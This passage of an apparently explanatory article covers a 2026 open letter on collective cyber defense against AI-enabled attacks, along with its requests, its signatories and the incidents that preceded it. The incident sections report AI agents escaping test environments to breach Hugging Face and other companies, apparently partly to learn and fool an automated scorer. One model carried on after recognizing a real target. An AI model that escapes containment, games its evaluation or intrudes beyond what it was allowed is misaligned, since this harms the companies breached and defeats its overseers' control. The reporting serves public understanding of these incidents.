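# The August 2026 open letter on collective cyber defense against AI-enabled attacks

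## What led to the letter

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, published an open letter titled *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. More than 100 organizations initially signed it, including OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google and the cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The signatories warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which an AI model does part or all of the work, will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. They set out tasks for every organization, for security vendors, for governments and for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models.

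By the time of the letter, developers had spent half a year restricting some of their models because they were so good at hacking. In July, it emerged that several models had broken into outside companies' systems while being tested.

### From a flaw to an attack

Large programs contain mistakes, and some are vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. Bugs in old code are the familiar kind, but the signatories also list excessive permissions, misconfigured systems and weak authentication, which means poor checks on who is logging in. A vulnerability does no harm until someone finds it and works out an exploit, the code or method that uses it. The exploit typically gives the attacker access to one machine. The attacker looks there for passwords and keys, uses them to reach other machines, then steals data, locks it up for ransom or shuts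 down a service.

The most serious targets are in critical infrastructure, the systems that essential services such as water, power, hospitals and banking depend on. Some of these systems include operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), for example, are OT that opens valves and switches pumps, so an attack on them can cut off a town's water.

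A patch is a correction to software that stops the exploit from working on any machine that has installed it. Someone has to notice the flaw, write the patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, and an attacker who learns of the flaw can strike at any time until that work is finished. A bad patch can halt a hospital's computers just as an attack can, which is why the signatories refer to "verified fixes", meaning repairs that someone has tested and shown to close the weakness without breaking the system. Some machines cannot be stopped for repairs, so their operators leave the flaw in place and use a compensating control, such as disconnecting the device from the internet.

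Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two software flaws that went unnoticed for many years until an AI model found them. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine running it crash that machine remotely. The other had lasted 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers patched both. Anthropic says the flaws lasted so long because very few people had the skill to find and exploit them. That scarcity protected everyone who ran the software, and a model with the same skill removes that protection.

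Cyber-capable AI means a model that can find, exploit or repair vulnerabilities at a useful level. The same model can help both attackers and defenders because much of their work is the same. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often have to build an exploit to prove that the flaw is real and later to check that the fix works. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair their own code or break into somebody else's system, and the request reads the same in both cases. Training a model to refuse such requests hinders defenders, but allowing all of them helps attackers.

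Trusted access is the industry's compromise, in which the developer checks who its users are and gives vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions on security work. It works only while the developer controls the model, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that open models are commonly estimated to be three to six months behind the best closed ones. The signatories refer to a "defenders' window", the limited time in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

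### Restricted models, February to June

OpenAI began its trusted-access scheme on 5 February 2026, the day it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that this was its first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, but chose to act as if it might. The public version was trained to refuse plainly malicious requests, and automated monitors checked for suspicious activity. Security teams that needed a more permissive version could apply to an invitation-only program.

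On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, as part of a defensive effort called Project Glasswing.

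OpenAI followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a variant of the general model GPT-5.4, adjusted to refuse less security work and able to analyze finished software without its source code. Only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers could use it. Anthropic had withheld a general-purpose model because of its skill, while OpenAI kept its general model on sale and withheld a less restricted version. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Altman announced on 30 April for what he called critical cyber defenders, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. By the summer, OpenAI's trusted-access program for cyber defense was called Daybreak.

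On June 22, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform attack and defense within months. Four days later OpenAI previewed its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and this time restricted access to the flagship itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reported that the US government had asked for the limit and that OpenAI had shared the names of the approved partners with officials. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and planned a wider release within weeks.

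These measures governed who could use a model but did not address what a model might do inside its developer's laboratory before release, with the safeguards switched off.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had entered some of the live systems that run its service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole operation to an autonomous system of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its published software was clean. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model had carried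 out the attack.

OpenAI also did not know who was behind the breach when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes an internal alert on 19 July, evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and a public admission on 21 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which carried out most of the attack. No person had directed them to attack anyone. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability on ExploitGym, without the safeguards of its public products, when they got out of the test environment and onto the internet.

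Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from 9 to 13 July. Most failed, as Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July, so the figure reflects persistence more than damage. A human intruder whose attempts keep failing runs short of time or patience, but software can easily keep trying, and a few successes were enough to breach the company's systems. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

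The defenders also used AI and encountered the dual-use problem. Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack by giving the intruder's commands to leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The openness of such models worries people, but it let the staff run GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finish in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

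Pressure on OpenAI to explain itself grew quickly. On 24 July it promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A week later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman requesting a briefing because they were concerned that the company seemed to have failed to detect the activity as it happened. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena.

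The 37-page report came out on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the missed chances. In May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but stopped short of saying that an earlier response would have prevented the breach.

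According to the report, the agents had also got into a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs, a user's account at another service that OpenAI did not name, and OpenAI's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked for, covering only the events of 7 to 13 July. They counted about 700 agents taking part in the attack, and concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Earlier accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The breach is strong evidence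 for one part of the letter's warning, that a model can carry out a large intrusion into a real company, but it has little bearing on how soon criminals will have a model as good.

### Anthropic's and Meta's incidents

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of a total of three outside organizations. The earliest cases dated from April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed nothing.

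| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data | Recognized the system as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
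| Unreleased research model | Broke into one company's internet-facing application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic found somewhat encouraging, though it warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic said that someone had left the internet connection open by mistake and that the model's instructions stated there was none, whereas several news reports said Claude had broken out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models had. On that basis, Anthropic classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet, but it fits less well with the conduct of Opus 4.7, which carried on after it had recognized a real company's systems.

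Meta then announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, but did not name the company. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and asked about the firm's containment and monitoring. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after finishing its investigation.

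Three leading developers had now reported break-ins within about two weeks, but the cases were not fully independent, because the testing firm Irregular had supplied the environment for Anthropic's three incidents and had also run Meta's test. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular traced the Meta breach to the same fault in its setup, and maintained that the model had neither escaped nor done anything sophisticated. Anthropic likewise reported that its models had relied on basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Only the OpenAI case involved an escape through a previously unknown flaw. The other four intrusions suggest that ordinary companies had left openings that a model could find without being especially good at hacking.

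### The report and the letter, a day apart

OpenAI published its report on 26 August and the letter on 27 August. The letter mentions none of the July incidents. Hugging Face signed it, as TechInformed reported in *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

Much of the press coverage treated the two as connected. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) took the letter as a sign that large companies increasingly doubt whether AI laboratories can control their models. The letter's text offers little support for that inference. The signatories write about attackers and about weaknesses that have built up over years. They come closest to the events of July in the tasks they list for frontier AI companies, which include making the identities of AI agents traceable and sharing good practice in continuous monitoring.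 Both measures would have helped OpenAI in June, but a letter drafted in the spring could just as easily have included them.

Much of the letter's argument dated from the spring. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan dated 29 April, already called for putting AI-powered defense into many more hands because attackers were using the same capabilities. By August, other events besides the breach also supported the argument, including an attack on US water systems with an apparently AI-generated script. More than 100 organizations can hardly have read and approved the letter overnight, so work on it must have begun before the report appeared.

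None of this explains why the two came out a day apart. OpenAI published both and presumably chose both dates. It may have wanted to follow an embarrassing admission with a constructive proposal, or both may have been ready in the same week. The letter gives no reason for its date. A looser connection is easier to defend. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reported on the morning of the letter that OpenAI was presenting the breach as a warning to everyone, so the July breach likely added urgency to a case the company had been making since the spring.

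## What the letter says and asks for

The letter is a little over 700 words long. It opens with a warning and three principles, then makes requests to four groups, which take up about half the text. OpenAI and the other signatories write "we propose", "we think" and "we call on", but never that they commit to anything. SecurityWeek called the letter a pledge in its headline, *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*, which is too strong, because the signatories only recommend a course of action to everybody, themselves included.

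### The warning

The signatories begin by saying there is a "limited window" to strengthen defenses. They write that AI-enabled attacks "will" become far more common and more sophisticated "in the coming months", as models around the world grow more capable, and they name hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet as being at risk. They give no evidence or probability for this, and no figure for the increase. They also don't identify the attackers, who could be criminals, governments or AI agents acting without direction, as OpenAI's did in July.

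The signatories write that attacks will grow in the "coming months", but they do not say how long the window for defenders will stay open. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* conflated the two and reported that organizations had only months to prepare. The letter's wording is more cautious and also harder to disprove, since nobody can show that a window of unstated length has closed.

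At the end of its opening, the letter says that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years. The signatories believe that decisive action now could leave the digital world "much more secure" than before.

### Three principles

The signatories argue that "status quo security won't be enough". They blame familiar weaknesses such as old bugs and weak authentication, along with "technical debt in legacy systems", meaning the upgrades and repairs that owners of old systems have put off. AI caused none of these problems, and attackers already exploit them without it, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) pointed out. Much of the work is therefore ordinary maintenance that would be worth doing even if the warning were wrong. The signatories add that security teams have long been short of resources, particularly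 in critical infrastructure.

They next call for giving more defenders cyber-capable AI, which can supply specialist skills to teams that lack them and make routine security work faster and cheaper. Sharing the results helps more defenders. If one water utility tests a patch for a pump controller and finds that it works, others with the same controller can install it with less testing.

The last principle is a collective response. The signatories write that cyber capabilities are advancing worldwide and that this "can be a net positive: no single company should control the future". A few lines earlier, they give the worldwide advance of capable models as the reason for their warning. The two statements are compatible if defenders gain more from the advance than attackers do, but the signatories do not argue that they will. They conclude that the world needs new partnerships and higher security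 standards, and they do not discuss slowing the advance as another possible response.

### The four lists of requests

The signatories ask every organization to treat work on its defenses as an incident that "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". They want each organization to fix its worst weaknesses first, check that the fixes work, and set higher standards for the software it buys or builds, including code written by AI. Over the longer term, they ask it to rebuild its systems around "least privilege", giving each person or program only the access their work requires, and "defense in depth", using several layers of protection so that a single failure does not expose everything. They recommend cheaper AI models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems.

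The signatories want security vendors and their technology partners to keep testing defenses against the hacking abilities of frontier models, and to help critical-infrastructure operators install AI tools and verify fixes. They should also work with equipment manufacturers and system integrators (the firms that assemble industrial systems) to produce patches and interim guidance. Vendors are also asked to share threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and tested playbooks (step-by-step plans for responding to an attack).

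The signatories ask governments to coordinate defense from the local to the international level and to pay for it, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They also want governments to "impose costs on attackers" but do not explain the phrase, which could cover anything from prosecutions and sanctions to hacking back.

The letter also asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access programs, although AI developers run the best-known ones. A government could help vet applicants, pay for their access or press developers to admit more of them. The letter does not define the term, and news outlets have explained it in different ways. *OpenAI等100多家公司发表联名信 呼吁全社会集体防御AI黑客攻击* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Chinese by 凤凰网科技, described the programs as giving selected companies stronger models before the public gets them. OpenAI's own program began instead with a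 less restricted version of a model. A hospital might benefit from either, but early access would be of little use if the model refused to analyze an attack.

The signatories first ask frontier AI companies to provide "responsible model access", "significant funding", training and practical support, especially to critical-infrastructure defenders with few resources. They also ask the companies to build observability tools, which let people see what an AI system is doing, and to ensure that "agentic identities are traceable and accountable". An investigator could then work out whose agent had done what, which Hugging Face could not do in July. The signatories also want the companies to invest in private disclosure, which means telling a program's maintainers about a flaw before making it public, and to share credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers.

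### Which requests an outsider could check

The table lists the main requests and considers whether someone outside the organization could find out if it had done what the signatories ask.

| Who | Request | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Every organization | Make cyber defense an immediate leadership priority | Hardly; any board can say that it has |
| Every organization | Fix the highest-risk weaknesses and verify the fixes | Partly; scans reveal some flaws in internet-facing systems, but the rest takes an audit |
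| Every organization | Raise the security bar for what it buys, builds and deploys | Partly; some public contracts show the terms, but internal rules stay private |
| Every organization | Upgrade or replace systems to limit access and add layers of defense | Only with an audit |
| Every organization | Use cheaper models broadly and frontier models for the hardest problems | Hardly; this is an internal choice |
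| Every organization | Apply compensating controls where patching would disrupt essential services | Partly; a scan can show whether a device is still reachable from the internet |
| Security vendors | Test defenses continuously against frontier capabilities | Yes, if vendors publish methods and results |
| Security vendors | Make AI-powered defense usable for critical-infrastructure operators | Yes; operators can report what they received and at what price |
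| Security vendors | Work with manufacturers and integrators on patches and interim guidance | Mostly; manufacturers usually publish both |
| Security vendors | Share threat intelligence and tested playbooks | Partly; much of the sharing is private |
| Security vendors | Measure progress by organizations protected, speed of containment and whether fixes work | Yes in principle, given definitions and published figures |
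| Governments | Coordinate defense and strengthen existing channels | Partly; meetings and agreements are visible, but their effect is harder to see |
| Governments | Fund cyber defense, starting with essential services | Yes; budgets are usually public |
| Governments | Speed up the expansion of trusted access programs | Yes, if someone publishes membership figures |
| Governments | Give hospitals, water utilities and local governments defensive AI, testing and support | Yes; the recipients can confirm it |
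| Governments | Impose costs on attackers | Partly; sanctions and indictments are public, but covert operations are not |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide responsible model access, significant funding, training and support | Partly; outsiders can count money and users, but "responsible" and "significant" have no threshold |
| Frontier AI companies | Build observability tools and make agents traceable | Partly; anyone can inspect a released tool, but a company's own agents leave their traces in private logs |
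| Frontier AI companies | Share best practices in continuous monitoring | Yes, where they publish them |
| Frontier AI companies | Invest in authorized testing, private disclosure and verified fixes | Partly; published patches often credit whoever found the flaw |
| Frontier AI companies | Share tools, playbooks and credible threat assessments | Partly; recipients can confirm it, and some of the material will be public |

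The signatories' request to "make cyber defense an immediate leadership priority" is about what an organization's leaders care about most. As worded, a chief executive could satisfy it either with a speech or by canceling projects for a year and doubling the security budget. An outsider could look for indirect signs, such as a named executive in charge or a larger share of spending, but the signatories ask for neither. They also attach no date to "immediate."

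The request to "measure progress by how many organizations are protected" is different because it calls for a number, but someone still has to decide what "protected" means. A vendor that installed its software at 500 clinics might report 500 protected organizations, while a tester who attacked all 500 with permission might find that the software stopped the attack at only 300. Both counts would be honest, and anyone with the records could reproduce them. The count would also need a total for comparison, since protecting 500 of 600 clinics is very different from protecting 500 of 50,000.

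Speed of containment is also hard to measure, because it can be timed from when the intruder gets in or from when someone notices, and the average leaves out attacks that nobody notices. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July did not know that its models had broken in, so neither intrusion would have been counted. The third measure, whether fixes work, is the easiest to apply because a tester can repeat the original attack after the repair.

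These are the letter's only measures of success. The signatories apply them only to vendors and do not ask vendors to publish the results. It would be much easier to hold people to the letter if the signatories had asked all four groups for annual figures.

### What the letter leaves out

On the day of publication, Axios noted that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments, and SiliconANGLE added that it had no measurable targets. The signatories ask AI companies for "significant funding" and governments to fund cyber defense, but they name no sum and do not suggest how to divide the cost. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI announced three commitments of its own alongside the letter. A week later, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access. These promises do not bind the other signatories.

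The letter also doesn't assign any task to a named person or organization. It addresses "governments" without naming a country or agency, and it doesn't set up a body to coordinate the work or report on it. If no water utility in a region has received help by next year, it will be unclear whether the state, the national government, a vendor or an AI company failed to do its part.

The letter doesn't call for new legal duties either, such as minimum security standards, compulsory reporting of AI-enabled attacks or liability for companies that sell insecure software. Some signatories would presumably have objected to these, since many sell software themselves. General requests are easier for more than 100 organizations to agree on, which may explain much of what is missing. In CPO Magazine, John Strand, who owns a security company, found "some teeth" in only one recommendation, greater sharing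 of the technical signs of an attack.

The letter's most consequential omission is that it proposes no limit on building or releasing more capable models, even though the signatories expect attacks to worsen as models improve and some of them build the most capable models in the world. The letter does not ask for a test that a model must pass before release, or for a delay while defenders catch up. It does not mention open-weight models.

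### Did the wording change?

Some early press accounts describe a request that is not in the version of the letter OpenAI published. Axios reported that the signatories wanted frontier AI companies to give defenders access to their "most capable response models" whenever a major incident occurs. In copies of OpenAI's page saved on 27 and 29 August, the corresponding passage has only "responsible model access".

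The Axios version is much easier to check. After a major incident, the victim could say whether it had received a company's best model, whereas each company can decide for itself what counts as responsible access. The stronger wording would also have addressed the trouble Hugging Face's investigators had with safety filters in July.

One explanation is that Axios worked from an earlier draft. The article also appeared under another headline, as Sabin (2026), *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*. Its time stamps show that Axios published it at 17:00 UTC on 27 August and last changed it less than four minutes later. A finished story published exactly on the hour suggests that the reporter had the text in advance. The rest of the Axios sentence quotes the request for "significant funding, training, and hands-on support" word for word, so any earlier draft must have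 been close to the final version.

SiliconANGLE's article, updated that evening, provides some further support. It mentions "support during live incidents" and describes the list for frontier AI developers as the longest of the four. In the saved copies, that list is the shortest, at about 65 words, while the others have between 90 and just over 100. This mismatch would make sense if SiliconANGLE had seen a fuller list.

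Axios may also have paraphrased loosely, and others may have followed. The disputed phrase was not in quotation marks, and SiliconANGLE cites Axios elsewhere in its article. *百余家科技巨头联名警告* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, repeats the wording about major incidents, but it shares so many other points with Axios that it probably isn't independent evidence. It also lists power grids among the threatened services, though the letter does not mention them, so accounts of the text were not always exact. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026), published the same day, describes a request for AI access, money and training but does not mention incidents. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* quotes "responsible model access" directly.

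An earlier draft seems the more likely explanation, mainly because of SiliconANGLE's remark about the length of the list, but the question cannot be settled without the draft. If OpenAI did change the wording, it did so before someone saved the first copy on 27 August, either before the letter went online or within hours afterward. The page has no correction notice. Between 27 and 29 August, OpenAI left the requests unchanged and added only an invitation for other organizations to join, subject to its approval.

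## Who signed and who did not

Press counts of the signatories range from "more than 100" to "more than 150", mainly because the list kept growing. OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* and 新浪网's *116家公司发表联名信* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina, both give 116 names at publication. A copy of OpenAI's page saved the same day, 27 August, has 128, which fits the "nearly 130" in SecurityWeek and the "over 120" in TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*. By 28 August the total had passed 130, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. TechInformed reported more than 150 in early September, and OpenAI used the same figure, apparently the latest total, on 3 September.

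The list may also have lost a name. The security blog flyingpenguin, which attacked the letter, worked from the 116-name version and recorded National Australia Bank as a signatory. The bank is not among the 128 names. It may have withdrawn, or the blogger may have made a mistake.

OpenAI decides who appears. By 29 August it had added an invitation to the page, under which it lists approved organizations by name, without a logo. It does not publish its criteria for approval or the names of applicants, so an outsider cannot tell whether an unlisted organization never applied, is still waiting, or was turned down.

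The letter also has fewer independent supporters than signatories. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat both signed, as did Marsh and Oliver Wyman, which belong to the same group. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo did not sign, but it owns three of the signatories (Darktrace, Sophos and Proofpoint), as flyingpenguin pointed out.

### The 128 names by sector

The table counts each organization once, by its main business. Some placements are judgment calls. Google, for example, is listed under AI developers although it also runs a large cloud business. A few of the start-ups are obscure enough that classifying them differently could change the totals by three or four.

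| Sector | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist security vendors | 45 | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point, Okta, XBOW |
| Banks, payment companies and other financial firms | 20 | Citi, Capital One, BBVA, Visa, Mastercard, Zurich Insurance |
| Cloud, chip, hardware and internet infrastructure firms | 17 | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Cisco, Cloudflare |
| AI developers and AI application companies | 16 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Replit |
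| Consultancies and IT services firms | 11 | Accenture, KPMG, PwC, Capgemini, HCLTech |
| Business software and online commerce | 9 | SAP, Adobe, ServiceNow, Shopify |
| Telecoms | 3 | Deutsche Telekom, Lumen, Cape |
| Other | 7 | General Motors, Uber, Flexport, Center for Internet Security |

Many organizations outside the first row also sell security. They include all 11 consultancies and IT services firms and at least ten of the technology companies: Akamai, Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, Cloudflare, F5, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI itself, through Daybreak. With the 45 specialists, that makes at least 66 security sellers, just over half the list. This count excludes Mastercard, Lumen and Deutsche Telekom, which also have security businesses. Critics emphasized that many of the organizations warning about attacks sell protection against them.

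Even so, flyingpenguin exaggerates in saying that the sellers signed "unanimously". The blog's own table of absentees lists dozens of security companies, including Rapid7, Qualys and Arctic Wolf.

None of the 128 signatories runs a water system, a power grid or a hospital, although hospitals and water treatment plants are the letter's main examples of services at risk. On 3 September OpenAI described its supporters as coming from critical infrastructure as well as technology and finance. That is accurate if it refers to banks and telecoms, which most definitions count as critical infrastructure. CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* also listed big names in energy. The 128 include no energy company, so either one joined in the following days or the article is wrong.

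According to the blog flyingpenguin, either OpenAI never asked the hospitals and utilities, or it asked and they refused because they did not believe the forecast. The reason could also be more ordinary. A public utility or a hospital may need its board or lawyers to approve a political statement, and a small one may have nobody assigned to consider such things. Two operators of the internet's backbone did sign, contrary to the blog's claim that none did. Lumen and Deutsche Telekom both run long-distance networks that carry other companies' internet traffic, and both appear in the blog's own table.

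The absence of industrial equipment makers has drawn less notice. The request for critical-infrastructure patches depends on them, because usually only a PLC's manufacturer can write its patch. Flyingpenguin found no signature from Siemens, Schneider, Rockwell or Honeywell, nor from Dragos or Claroty, which specialize in protecting OT, and none of them appears on the longer list either. The vendors that did sign mostly protect office computers, cloud services and software code.

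The list is also heavily American. Of the 108 signatories that flyingpenguin could verify, 87 were based in the United States and six in the European Union. The 128-name version adds BBVA of Spain, HCLTech of India and a second Japanese company, NTT DATA, but is still heavily American. It includes no Chinese companies, although Chinese developers make several of the leading open-weight models.

### Absent AI companies and the July letter

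Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Apple and the French developer Mistral are not on the list of 128 signatories, and flyingpenguin did not find them among the first 116 either. Later signatories are harder to check because reports of the higher totals name only a few. TechInformed, writing when the total had passed 150, mentions none of the five. A late signature from Nvidia or Meta would probably have made news, so they most likely stayed off the list, judging by the lack of such reports.

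No public explanation has emerged from any of the five. flyingpenguin writes that Apple and Nvidia "declined" to endorse the letter but offers no evidence that OpenAI asked them. A company's absence from the list is not evidence that it refused to sign, and early lists can be misleading, as another open letter from the same summer shows.

That letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dates from 24 July, when US officials were considering restrictions on open-weight models. It is often associated with Nvidia because the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organizing it. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has 25 signatories.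 Google and OpenAI were not among them but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon was still missing on 26 July but had signed by 2 August. The absence of these three companies from the first list therefore did not mean that they opposed open models.

The signatories of the July letter concede that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models that they can run and adapt themselves, and that closed models can also be breached or misused in ways outsiders cannot see. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organizations.

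| Absent from the August list | Signed the July letter? | Other relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, among the first 25 | Announced in August that its own model had hacked another company |
| Mistral | Yes, among the first 25 | Releases open-weight models |
| Nvidia | Yes, among the first 25 | Has access to restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI |
| xAI | Not under its own name, but its owner SpaceX signed | SpaceX had helped launch a separate AI safety initiative in July |
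| Apple | No | Partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing |

Of the 128 August signatories, 35 were also on Microsoft's July list, including OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These signatories evidently saw no conflict between the two letters, which is a reason to doubt that Meta, Mistral and Nvidia stayed away in August because they prefer open models to trusted access.

Lack of access to the restricted models does not explain who signed and who did not either. According to the names flyingpenguin compiled, seven of the 11 outside partners Anthropic announced for Project Glasswing signed, and Apple, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation did not. Nine of the 17 participants OpenAI named for its own program in April signed. The other eight include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which already had the access that the signatories want governments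 to help expand.

Some companies that did not sign may have preferred a project of their own. PULSE's *Nvidia Open Weights Letter Doubled To 50 Without Amazon And Anthropic* (2026) includes a July headline reporting that Nvidia, SpaceX and Microsoft had launched an AI safety initiative, apparently the Open Secure AI Alliance. Microsoft later also signed OpenAI's letter, so membership did not rule out signing, but Nvidia and SpaceX may have felt less need for a second campaign led by a competitor or customer.

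### Hugging Face, Anthropic and the Center for Internet Security

Hugging Face signed the letter, which was organized by OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems about six weeks earlier. The letter mentions neither the breach nor OpenAI's conduct, so the signature does not show that Hugging Face forgave OpenAI or accepted its account of events. Hugging Face had practical reasons to support the requests. Commercial models had refused to help its staff investigate the attack, and the signatories want AI companies to give defenders better access. Hugging Face was also one of the first 25 signatories of the July letter. Its business depends on people sharing open models, and nothing in the August letter would restrict that.

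The breach also illustrates the signatories' point about ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with credentials that had already leaked onto the internet. Anyone who finds a leaked password can try it, and the usual remedy is to replace it.

Anthropic's signature surprised some observers more. The Irish Times called the company OpenAI's "archrival", and the two compete for the same security customers with their restricted models. They had also differed over the July letter, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon had all signed by 3 August. Axios described Anthropic as "notably absent" from it, and the company was still missing from Microsoft's list on that date. If the August letter had taken a position on open-weight models, OpenAI would probably have lost the signature of either Anthropic or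 Hugging Face, which may be one reason the letter leaves the subject out.

Agreement between OpenAI and its rival Anthropic is some evidence for the warning, because each has privately tested its own models and knows things about their hacking ability that outsiders do not. The evidence would be stronger if either had published those test results with the letter. Anthropic's support does not mean that it endorses OpenAI's particular program, since the signatories ask for "trusted access programs" in general and Anthropic runs its own.

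The Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, is the signatory that comes closest to representing the threatened services. It runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local bodies about threats and helps them respond to attacks. According to OpenAI, MS-ISAC serves thousands of public-sector organizations, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. None of these organizations signed in their own name, and the center's signature does not commit them to anything.

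The center has a direct interest in the letter's call for governments to fund cyber defense. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ended its funding agreement for MS-ISAC on 30 September 2025, so flyingpenguin describes the call as the center's "own budget request". The description is fair, but the center also works with underfunded defenders every day and probably knows better than any other signatory what they lack. It gained a further connection to OpenAI, the letter's organizer, on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a pilot with MS-ISAC to train some of those defenders.

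## Is the warning of attacks within months right?

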